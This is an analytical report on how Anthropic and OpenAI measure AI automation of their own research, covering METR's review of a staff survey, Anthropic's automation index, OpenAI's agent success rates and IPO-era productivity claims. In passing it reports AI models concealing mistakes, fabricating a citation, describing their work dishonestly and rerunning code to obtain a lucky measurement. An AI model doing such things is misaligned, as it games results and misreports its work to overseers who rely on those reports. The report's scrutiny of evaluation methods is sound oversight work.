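
METR rated each issue by how much it mattered. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty to a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably change that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. It dropped the two issues marked with an asterisk from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

| Problem | METR's rating |
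|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was a chance under 50% | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no* | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic ruled out full automation but not a large speedup short of it | Significant |
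| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and headings may have influenced answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The risk report left out the word "modest"* | Minor |

The survey's answer options were too coarse to support the conclusion. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer. If all 16 had thought the chance was 30%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, though few people would call a 30% chance very low. The forecast also covered only three months, while Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

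The follow-up could have biased the count even if nobody put pressure on the five. In an invented example, 30 of 100 employees think a model meets the threshold and 70 think it doesn't, but a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then shows 38 yeses, 14 of them mistaken, and 62 noes, 6 of them mistaken. If the company follows up only with those who said yes, it corrects the 14 mistakes and counts 24 yeses, fewer than the true 30. If it follows up with everyone, it counts 30.

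Anthropic's explanation adds to this concern. If all five misread the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the other 11 may have done the same, perhaps because they had a harder threshold in mind. Anthropic had a fair reason to question contradictory answers, but it could have sent everyone the same clarifying question. METR also noted that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

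The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of safeguards, so employees could tell that a yes pointed towards a higher level. The opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". METR didn't think it wrong to mention the purpose, but found it plausible that the title and opening line made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. It also thought they might understate the model's abilities because the label on the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". A respondent could easily take this as a hint about the expected answer.

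Sixteen people are too few to reveal a minority view reliably. If 10% of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. Taken at face value, the original five yes answers are compatible with anywhere from about 14% to 56% of staff holding that view.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the model accurately, since developers in its own trial had overrated AI's effect on their speed. That may not count against Anthropic, because people who overrate a model should be too ready to say that it can replace a researcher, so their answer is more convincing when they say it can't. But Anthropic asked staff what a new model could do with tools that didn't exist yet. METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model, and the forecasts could be wrong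 in either direction.

The risk report also left out the word "modest", which Anthropic had used when asking employees about improvements to scaffolding. This matters because an employee could believe that small changes wouldn't be enough but expect larger ones to work. On the code-speed test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, from 190 to 427 times faster.

### From an entry-level job to a catastrophe

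Even a flawless survey would have supported only the first step of Anthropic's argument. The company reasoned that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job can't fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator but wanted an explicit argument for that view, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields. It hadn't investigated the claim because it lacked expertise in areas like biological weapons.

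METR's more important objection for the question of acceleration is that an AI could speed up research without replacing a researcher. If an AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction of the research, it might not count as a replacement, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. The survey did ask about productivity, and the median respondent reported a gain of 100%, or twice the output. So a respondent could honestly report that Opus 4.6 doubled their output and that it couldn't take over a colleague's job.

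### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show it. From that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

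Part of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic reached its conclusion in February. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it published. The months without reports are also weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, because these companies don't publish much of their research.

METR (2026) advised people, when it announced the review, to read the original version, which covers the risk report as METR received it. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and finished both versions on 27 April.

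METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly for sensitive information, and removed nothing. But because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

A company's veto over reviews creates the same problem as unpublished trials, because outsiders may see only the reviews it tolerates. This is less of a concern here because METR was free to tell people it was reviewing the report, so they would have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish a review that found its evidence inadequate and exposed a miscount. A favourable review published under the same terms would deserve less trust, since a company has no reason to veto praise.

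Anthropic doesn't always get such a review. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not.

### The earlier survey of heavy users

For the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours testing the model on their own work, taking notes and keeping transcripts, before estimating their gains. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported a median gain of 100% (about 2x) and a mean of 220% (about 3.2x). Two described the model, with caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

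Anthropic had also decided beforehand what result would rule the threshold out. Fewer than half of the participants could say that the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job, and the median gain had to be below 3x. The mean gain was above 3x, so the result depended on using the median. Because Anthropic had fixed the rule in advance, it couldn't choose whichever average suited it after seeing the answers.

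For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule. If the model had met the threshold, Anthropic would broadly have expected "many affirmative responses" across most of its research areas. Opus 4.6 would have met both conditions of the older rule even on the first answers, since five of 16 is under half and the median gain was again 2x. The follow-up would then have been unnecessary.

Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. The 16 included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people also need substantial experience with a model to judge it. Heavy users are the more cautious choice for ruling out a danger, because they are the most likely to notice what a model can do. A "no" from them is stronger evidence than one from people who have hardly used it. METR asked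 Anthropic to describe in more detail what access future respondents have had to a model and for how long.

The change of sample also makes the two surveys a poor measure of progress. The mean gain fell from 220% to 152% although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model overall. One extreme answer can easily skew the mean in a group this small. Answers in the second survey ranged from 30% to 700%, and if only one person reported 700%, the mean of the other 15 answers was about 115%.

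### What changed with the next model

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which included a survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered these numbers, as one had for Opus 4.6, but it reported the answers without holding one.

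METR had sent its list of disagreements before the card came out, so the list may have influenced the change, though METR's review wasn't public until May. Reporting the raw answers removed the bias from following up with only some respondents, but the sample was still only 18 people. Anthropic described the results as "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an L4 researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that this was the wrong test, because ruling something out requires results that would be surprising if it were true. One yes and four answers of even odds would not be very surprising if the model were close to the threshold.

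By then the threshold had changed. Under the revised policy, a model would cross it if it could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The question about entry-level researchers is still relevant to the first condition but provides little evidence about the second.

Anthropic surveyed technical staff, who put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around 4x on average, compared with no AI. Under the rule for Opus 4.5, a median of 3x or more would have prevented Anthropic from ruling out the threshold, and its March poll of 130 research staff gave a median of 4x. Anthropic now argued that such gains don't carry over fully into research progress, partly because promising ideas still need computing power to test. It estimated that the overall speedup was below 2x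 and that staff gains would have to be roughly ten times larger for it to reach 2x.

That argument depends on how strongly progress responds to staff output. If progress rises as a fixed power of output and doubles when output rises 40x, the exponent is about 0.19, and a 4x gain in output speeds up progress by only 1.3x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the same 4x gain would speed up progress by about 2.1x, just over the threshold. But if staff overrated their gains and the true figure was closer to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x, even Greenblatt's exponent would give only about 1.3x. When a company uses staff estimates to rule out acceleration, people's tendency to overrate AI makes the conclusion safer.

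The most significant factor in Anthropic's decision was its everyday experience of the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the safety policy, rather than either survey. The company published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments, mostly to get a lucky speed measurement. In another, a user kept finding factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, even after twice asking it to check its facts. Anthropic selected these examples to illustrate its view, so they can't show how often such failures happen. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to outsiders.

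## Research automation measures published by Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview largely on one executive's experience. OpenAI, which wants the law to require reporting of such measures, released its own eleven days before Anthropic's and added to them in November. Most of these figures come from records of work, so they depend less than survey results do on how fast people feel they are working. But both companies relied on AI models for much of the work of interpreting those records.

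### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic rates work on a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, from AL0 to AL5. Levels 1 and 2 cover lesser forms of assistance. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the others:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
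| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

A researcher might ask Claude to find out why two training runs that should have matched gave different results. Claude leads the task if it reads the logs, tests the possible causes and gives her an answer to approve, but it collaborates if she tells it which cause to test at each step.

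IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how staff did this work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL ratings. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

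The 26% figure depends on how the categories are weighted. If monitoring experiments made up 40% of tasks but 10% of working hours, and Claude led only those, the index would be 40% if weighted by tasks and 10% if weighted by hours. IT之家 and Mint describe the sampling and the rating but not the weights. The index may also leave out work with no written record, such as thinking or talking to a colleague in person, and Claude probably contributes least to that work.

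The index also depends on which month's list of work Anthropic used. If it used the July list for both dates, the list includes work that people took on because Claude had become good at it. Suppose such jobs took up 10% of staff time in February and 26% by July, and Claude went from leading none of them to leading them all. The index would rise from 0 to 26% on July's mix of work, but only to 10% on February's. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post objected more broadly that the fraction of work AI does is a poor measure because AI changes what work a company does.

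The rise may also look more sudden than the change behind it, because a task counts towards the 26% only when it reaches AL4. Suppose Claude's independence varies between tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount every three months. If 1% of tasks were above the line at first, the share would go like this:

| Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
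| 1% | 7% | 26% | 58% | 85% |

The first three numbers look like acceleration, even though Claude improves at a constant rate throughout. The last two are not a forecast, because the real tasks may not follow a bell curve.

The index also doesn't give a speedup. Suppose the shares are measured in the hours the work would take by hand, with Claude leading 26%, collaborating on 64% and making no difference to the other 10%. If Claude makes the work it leads 3x faster and the collaborative work 1.2x faster, the total speedup is about 1.4x. If the gains are 10x and 2x, it is about 2.2x. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the figures the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They are good evidence that Claude does much more of the work than it used to, but they don't show how much sooner the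 work gets done.

### Claude as a rater of Claude's work

Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

A separate grader offers limited protection when it is also a Claude model, because the two may make the same mistakes. Some of the records they read are probably Claude's own accounts of what it did, and AI models don't always describe their work honestly. In the same week, according to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models had concealed mistakes and made up a citation. A researcher's spoken advice leaves no record, so a task that needed a lot of guidance could look as if Claude had led it. The grader might also rate Claude too low, because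 people may discuss a difficult task at length on Slack and hardly mention the routine ones that Claude handled alone.

If the grader wrongly counted 10% of the tasks that Claude didn't lead as Claude-led, an index of 26% would mean a true share of about 18%. If it instead missed a fifth of the tasks that Claude did lead, the true share would be about 33%. The first kind of error must have been rare in February, when the index was under 1%, because a 10% error rate would have put it at 10% or more. So if Anthropic used the same grader and rules for both months, most of the rise is probably real. The main remaining doubt is that many more tasks were probably close to the AL4 threshold by August, and those are the easiest to misjudge.

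Anthropic's staff would know the tasks better than Claude does, but their ratings would bring back the problems of self-report, including their interest in the company's success. Outside raters wouldn't have that interest, but they would need access to confidential records and help understanding them. They could rate 400 randomly chosen tasks instead of all of them, which would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points, enough to distinguish 26% from 18%. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor these metrics.

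### How OpenAI judges whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

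The most informative measure in the report is the agents' success rate on real requests from research staff. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had done what the person asked, on tasks where OpenAI could verify the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

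The November report covers success without such help. Between March and October it rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, as figures from OpenAI and from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on it, show:

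| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference) | 25% |

Because of these differences, the average success rate can rise even if the agents do not improve. If staff at first gave agents nine inference jobs for every monitoring job, and later gave them equal numbers of both, the average would rise from 30% to 52% at the rates in the table. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could also have hidden progress, if researchers gave agents harder jobs as the agents improved. Reporting the trend for a fixed mix of tasks would show which effect was larger.

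Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes also makes the success rate less certain. If the classifier couldn't decide on 30% of sessions, and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The time estimates are probably rough too. If they are as imprecise as a model's time estimates for METR staff's work, a "three-hour" task could take one hour or nine.

Even an exact success rate would not be enough to calculate the time saved, which also depends on how long people spend checking the work. Suppose a job takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs half an hour to hand it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, she does the job herself. With 23% success she spends 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, a speedup of 1.07x. With 46% she spends 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4x. If handing over the job and checking the result takes an hour instead,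 the agent slows her down at 23% and speeds her up by only 1.15x at 46%. Checking can easily take that long, since TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Naam's case that reliability was flat

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue against the idea that AI will soon run AI research by itself. He noted that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that the July result was similar to the result for January to July as a whole, which would mean reliability had barely improved.

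He compared this with a forecast from benchmarks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the task length METR measures doubles with each five-point rise on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, should succeed on 80% of tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's records.

After OpenAI's second report, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, which had published a similar chart. The 16 minutes already allows for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He found that the length grew from June to October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

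Success on two-to-four-hour tasks had meanwhile doubled. The two findings are compatible if the agents improved mainly on long tasks. Suppose the chance of success p falls with task length t, in minutes, along this curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = log 4 − b·log₂(t/15)

The first term fixes success at 80% for a 15-minute task, and b sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Choosing b so that a three-hour task matches OpenAI's two-to-four-hour figure gives 0.72 for March and 0.43 for October:

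| Task length | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (fixed) | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 48% | 63% |
| 3 hours (matched to OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| 6 hours (predicted) | 13% | 36% |
| 6 hours (OpenAI, 4–8 hours) | 13% | 35% |

The curve matches the two figures that weren't used to fit it. It shows no improvement on 15-minute tasks, while the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from 57 to 139 minutes. This is only an illustration, since Naam's 15-minute figure covers January to July and OpenAI changed its method before November. But it shows that progress can look flat when measured at 80% success and rapid when measured at 50%.

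The reliability level that matters depends on what the agents are for. Naam is concerned with research done without people, where an agent must complete many steps in a row. At 80% reliability per step, it gets through ten steps without a failure about 11% of the time. A researcher who checks the work can save time at much lower reliability, as in the three-hour job. So the flat line is good evidence against AI research running itself today, but weak evidence against a speedup for human researchers.

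The gap between benchmarks and real work is also hard to interpret. Naam accepts that the tasks differ, and mentions an estimate that experts may need only a tenth of the time METR assigns to a task. In November he put the gap at OpenAI at 33-fold. A tenfold difference in how the two sources measure time would reduce that to about threefold. There is also no human baseline for how often a colleague given the same short requests would finish without asking a question.

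Other commentators disagree about how much today's reliability reveals about the future. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Theo Jaffee drew much the same conclusion as Naam from OpenAI's data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve very suddenly at AI research, as they did at mathematics. Seven months of flat data can't settle that dispute.

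### What spending and hypothetical trades measure

OpenAI also reported how much its researchers use the agents, valued at the prices customers pay. According to the investor Tunguz, the median researcher used $14 worth a day in late March and $2,400 worth by October, when the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Median use rose about 170-fold while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

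These figures measure an input, and an agent that runs all night and fails can cost as much as one that succeeds. List prices also overstate what the usage costs OpenAI, and switching to a more expensive model raises the total even if people do the same work. Spending is normally evidence of value because buyers give up money they could use elsewhere. If the researchers pay nothing, they have reason to keep adding agents until one more is hardly worth the effort of starting, so the last dollar of the $2,400 may be worth almost nothing to them.

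Running time has the same weakness. In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, though Tunguz called it OpenAI's "3x claim" about productivity. In a passage about usage, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* mentions that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. That number presumably counts what the agents produced, since it is implausible that researchers became 124 times as productive.

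By October the running time was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about eight per working day for people who work five days a week, so comparing 5.7 directly with the earlier 3.1 would understate the growth.

The questions about trades at least ask people what they would give up. The median answers from OpenAI's 101 research staff were 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount in exchange for three months with the agents. These answers imply smaller gains than they seem to. A team that would be equally happy with 60% of its people and agents, or all of its people and no agents, values each person as about 1.7x as productive with agents. The answer about computing power implies a gain of only about 1.34x in researchers' output, because under Greenblatt's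 rule, losing 30% of computing power cuts the pace of research to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of what it was, and agents would have to make up for that.

Both numbers are far below the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported in March, but they are estimates based on hypothetical losses of chips or colleagues, not measurements. Respondents may never have faced such a choice, and they may have been reluctant to give up teammates or especially protective of chips because chips are scarce. A three-month limit also changes the answer, since a team can put off some work for three months but not for a year. The two questions produced different gains for the same tools, which suggests that the answers depend partly on what people were asked to give up.

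In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024. A large productivity gain would make this result more likely. But researchers could also prefer the newest model because it is available at any hour and they can ask it basic questions without embarrassment, even if the engineer's help led to better results.

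### Signs of faster research

Besides counting activity, OpenAI asked where the main ideas in its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These accounts are a few people's recollections, but they cover where ideas come from, which counts of code don't measure.

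The September report also describes a fall in posts on a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. One team had stopped holding help sessions. Staff don't post fewer questions to impress anyone, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had replaced it. The fall is decent evidence that agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer, which frees those colleagues' time, but it doesn't show whether the answers are as good.

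Figures closer to the end of the research process are less dramatic. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on its own version of Epoch's capabilities index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That would be 17% faster, but TechRadar notes that the two versions use different benchmarks.

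Another measure, from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text after pre-training. Progress on this measure sped up steeply in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. That admission deserves some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi called the measure useful but pointed out that it leaves out everything after pre-training, and that companies are hard to compare because their data and the way their models split up text differ.

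### Comparing the companies and checking their figures

OpenAI's success rates show a trend better than Anthropic's small, changing staff surveys because they cover several months of real requests. The rates also include many failures, such as the 75% of inference coding tasks that agents didn't complete alone. Naam used OpenAI's own chart to argue against rapid automation, which he could not have done with a single favourable average. He criticised Anthropic for releasing less detailed data.

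Nobody can use these measures to tell which company is further along, because they measure different things. Anthropic sorted tasks using Epoch AI's scale of how independently AI works. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of the kinds of work in AI research, which runs from deciding what to do to communicating the results. It sorted the text its agents produced by kind of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. On Anthropic's scale, an OpenAI researcher whose agent fails half its three-hour tasks could still count as letting AI lead most of her work.

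Outsiders also don't have access to the sessions and ratings behind the averages, so they can't apply one company's method to the other's records or recalculate the trend for a fixed mix of tasks. Neither company compares its researchers with similar people working without the agents.

OpenAI has shown that it can track what happens when a tool becomes harder to use. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. If some research teams lost their coding agents for a few weeks, comparing their experiments and results with those of other teams would give a rough estimate of the agents' effect. The September report includes no such comparison.

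## What companies gain from productivity claims

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which of their productivity measures to publish and when, and their readers favor different results. A customer considering Claude Code would like to hear that it saves a lot of time, and an investor would like to hear that Anthropic will stay ahead. But Anthropic's safety policy calls for more caution once acceleration passes a threshold, so a small gain is more convenient in a risk assessment.

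A large productivity gain can impress lawmakers whatever the company wants from them. A company that wants regulation can cite the gain as evidence that AI is moving fast, and one that wants prestige can cite it as evidence that the country has a valuable industry to protect. Every company also has a reason to be vague, since a detailed account of what sped up its research would help competitors catch up. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave this as one reason for withholding details from METR's published assessment.

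| Reader | Convenient answer | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Large gain | 67% more merged pull requests per engineer, on a product page |
| Investors | Large gain that rivals can't match | Over 45x as much code per engineer, in the prospectus |
| People applying safety thresholds | Small gain | No current model judged to have crossed the threshold |
| Lawmakers | Large gain | An essay with the 8x figure that also asked for a way to pause AI |
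| Competitors | Little detail | Causes of the speedup withheld |

### Anthropic's figures on the way to the stock market

On the January 2026 product page that advertised the 67%, Anthropic also put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% and called pull requests a close proxy for shipping features. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, AI agents increased pull requests far more than releases, which is a reason to doubt that the proxy is close.

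On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus for a share sale to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the same week it published *When AI builds itself*, with the 80% and 8x figures and the poll in which staff estimated a 4x gain. The Decoder reported that the essay also called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, so Anthropic was probably writing partly for governments. But the numbers also reached investors. Later that month Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, mentioned the 8x chart on a podcast. The investing site 24/7 Wall St. reported this in *Anthropic Technical Expert* (2026), next to an offer of an analyst's ten favourite AI stocks.

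Anthropic's public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic didn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also warned that several of its operating metrics had not been independently verified.

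If the 45x and the earlier 8x measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. It is hard to believe that useful work rose as much. Kwa in effect took the square root of the rise in code to estimate the rise in a researcher's output, which turned 8x into 2.8x. The same step would turn 45x into 6.7x, and applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to that would mean research goes 2.8x faster from labour alone. METR's estimate, which uses a more recent baseline, is about 2x. Either the conversion doesn't hold at such volumes or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

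The two figures may also describe different engineers. The essay's 8x was for the "typical" engineer, while the 45x is an average, which a few heavy users can raise a lot. If nine engineers each merge 8 times as much code as before and one merges 378 times as much, the average is 45x, but the typical engineer's figure is still 8x.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes another figure from the amended filing. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own monthly use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so its total spending on them is higher. For example, if a company spent $100 million a month on ordinary pay and $200 million on shares, $101 million of Claude use would exceed ordinary pay but be only about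 a third of total pay. The comparison is also good advertising for a company that charges by use, because a customer who followed Anthropic's example would expect to spend more on Claude than on salaries.

Anthropic also compared its revenue with its headcount. Third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while headcount rose from 940 to 5,300. Revenue per employee therefore rose about 15-fold, which Anthropic attributed partly to Claude's help across the company. But revenue depends mainly on how much customers want the models, so revenue per employee could still have jumped if people had written all the code by hand and the models had been just as good.

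Business Standard's account of the filing mentions these counts and ratios but none of Anthropic's staff surveys. Lawyers may have preferred numbers that the company can prove from its own records.

### What became of the offering

Anthropic first set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It then sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and later fell somewhat, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). These investors were probably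 the least able to judge what an undefined "contribution" was worth.

The offer price can't show whether the productivity figures raised it, because investors also saw that revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. But Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, so if the figures raised investors' valuation by even 1%, they added about $11 billion.

Anthropic will still need investors after the sale. By 10 November it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, including $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its employees also have a direct stake, since those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. The people who answer Anthropic's surveys about Claude therefore often own shares in the company.

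Public shareholders have limited power over the company because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, adding "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the votes to keep that promise. But Amodei risked little by making it after the shares had sold, and delaying a profitable model would be much stronger evidence that he meant it.

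### What Anthropic told its safety readers

In April, Anthropic said in a safety document that it was "well short of" doubling its pace of research. In August it published a risk report that, according to METR, understated the acceleration under way. In its prospectus, it told investors that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position".

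All three statements could be honest, since they cover different months and a pace can keep accelerating without having doubled. But each one leans toward what its readers reward, and METR's criticism suggests that timing doesn't fully explain the difference, at least in August.

Anthropic then brought the two accounts closer together. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company added in an amended filing on 2 November that it might soon meet its own definition of sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration right away, and might miss one again.

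Outsiders can't tell why the company made the change. It may have been responding to new internal data, to METR's staff, who had been examining it since August, or to a request from the SEC. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff can ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, but that companies also revise filings for their own reasons.

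Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the prospectus still plays down the danger, because Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have each Claude help build the next, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, the main reason to buy the shares is the possibility that Claude will help build its successors, which is also what worries safety staff most.

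### OpenAI's case for compulsory reporting

OpenAI has competed for investors too. A funding round announced in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, but by June Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. In September OpenAI announced its "automated research intern". It had set that goal beforehand, so the timing is weak evidence that it was responding to Anthropic. Still, a company that wants to catch up with a more valuable rival benefits from announcing that it has met a research goal.

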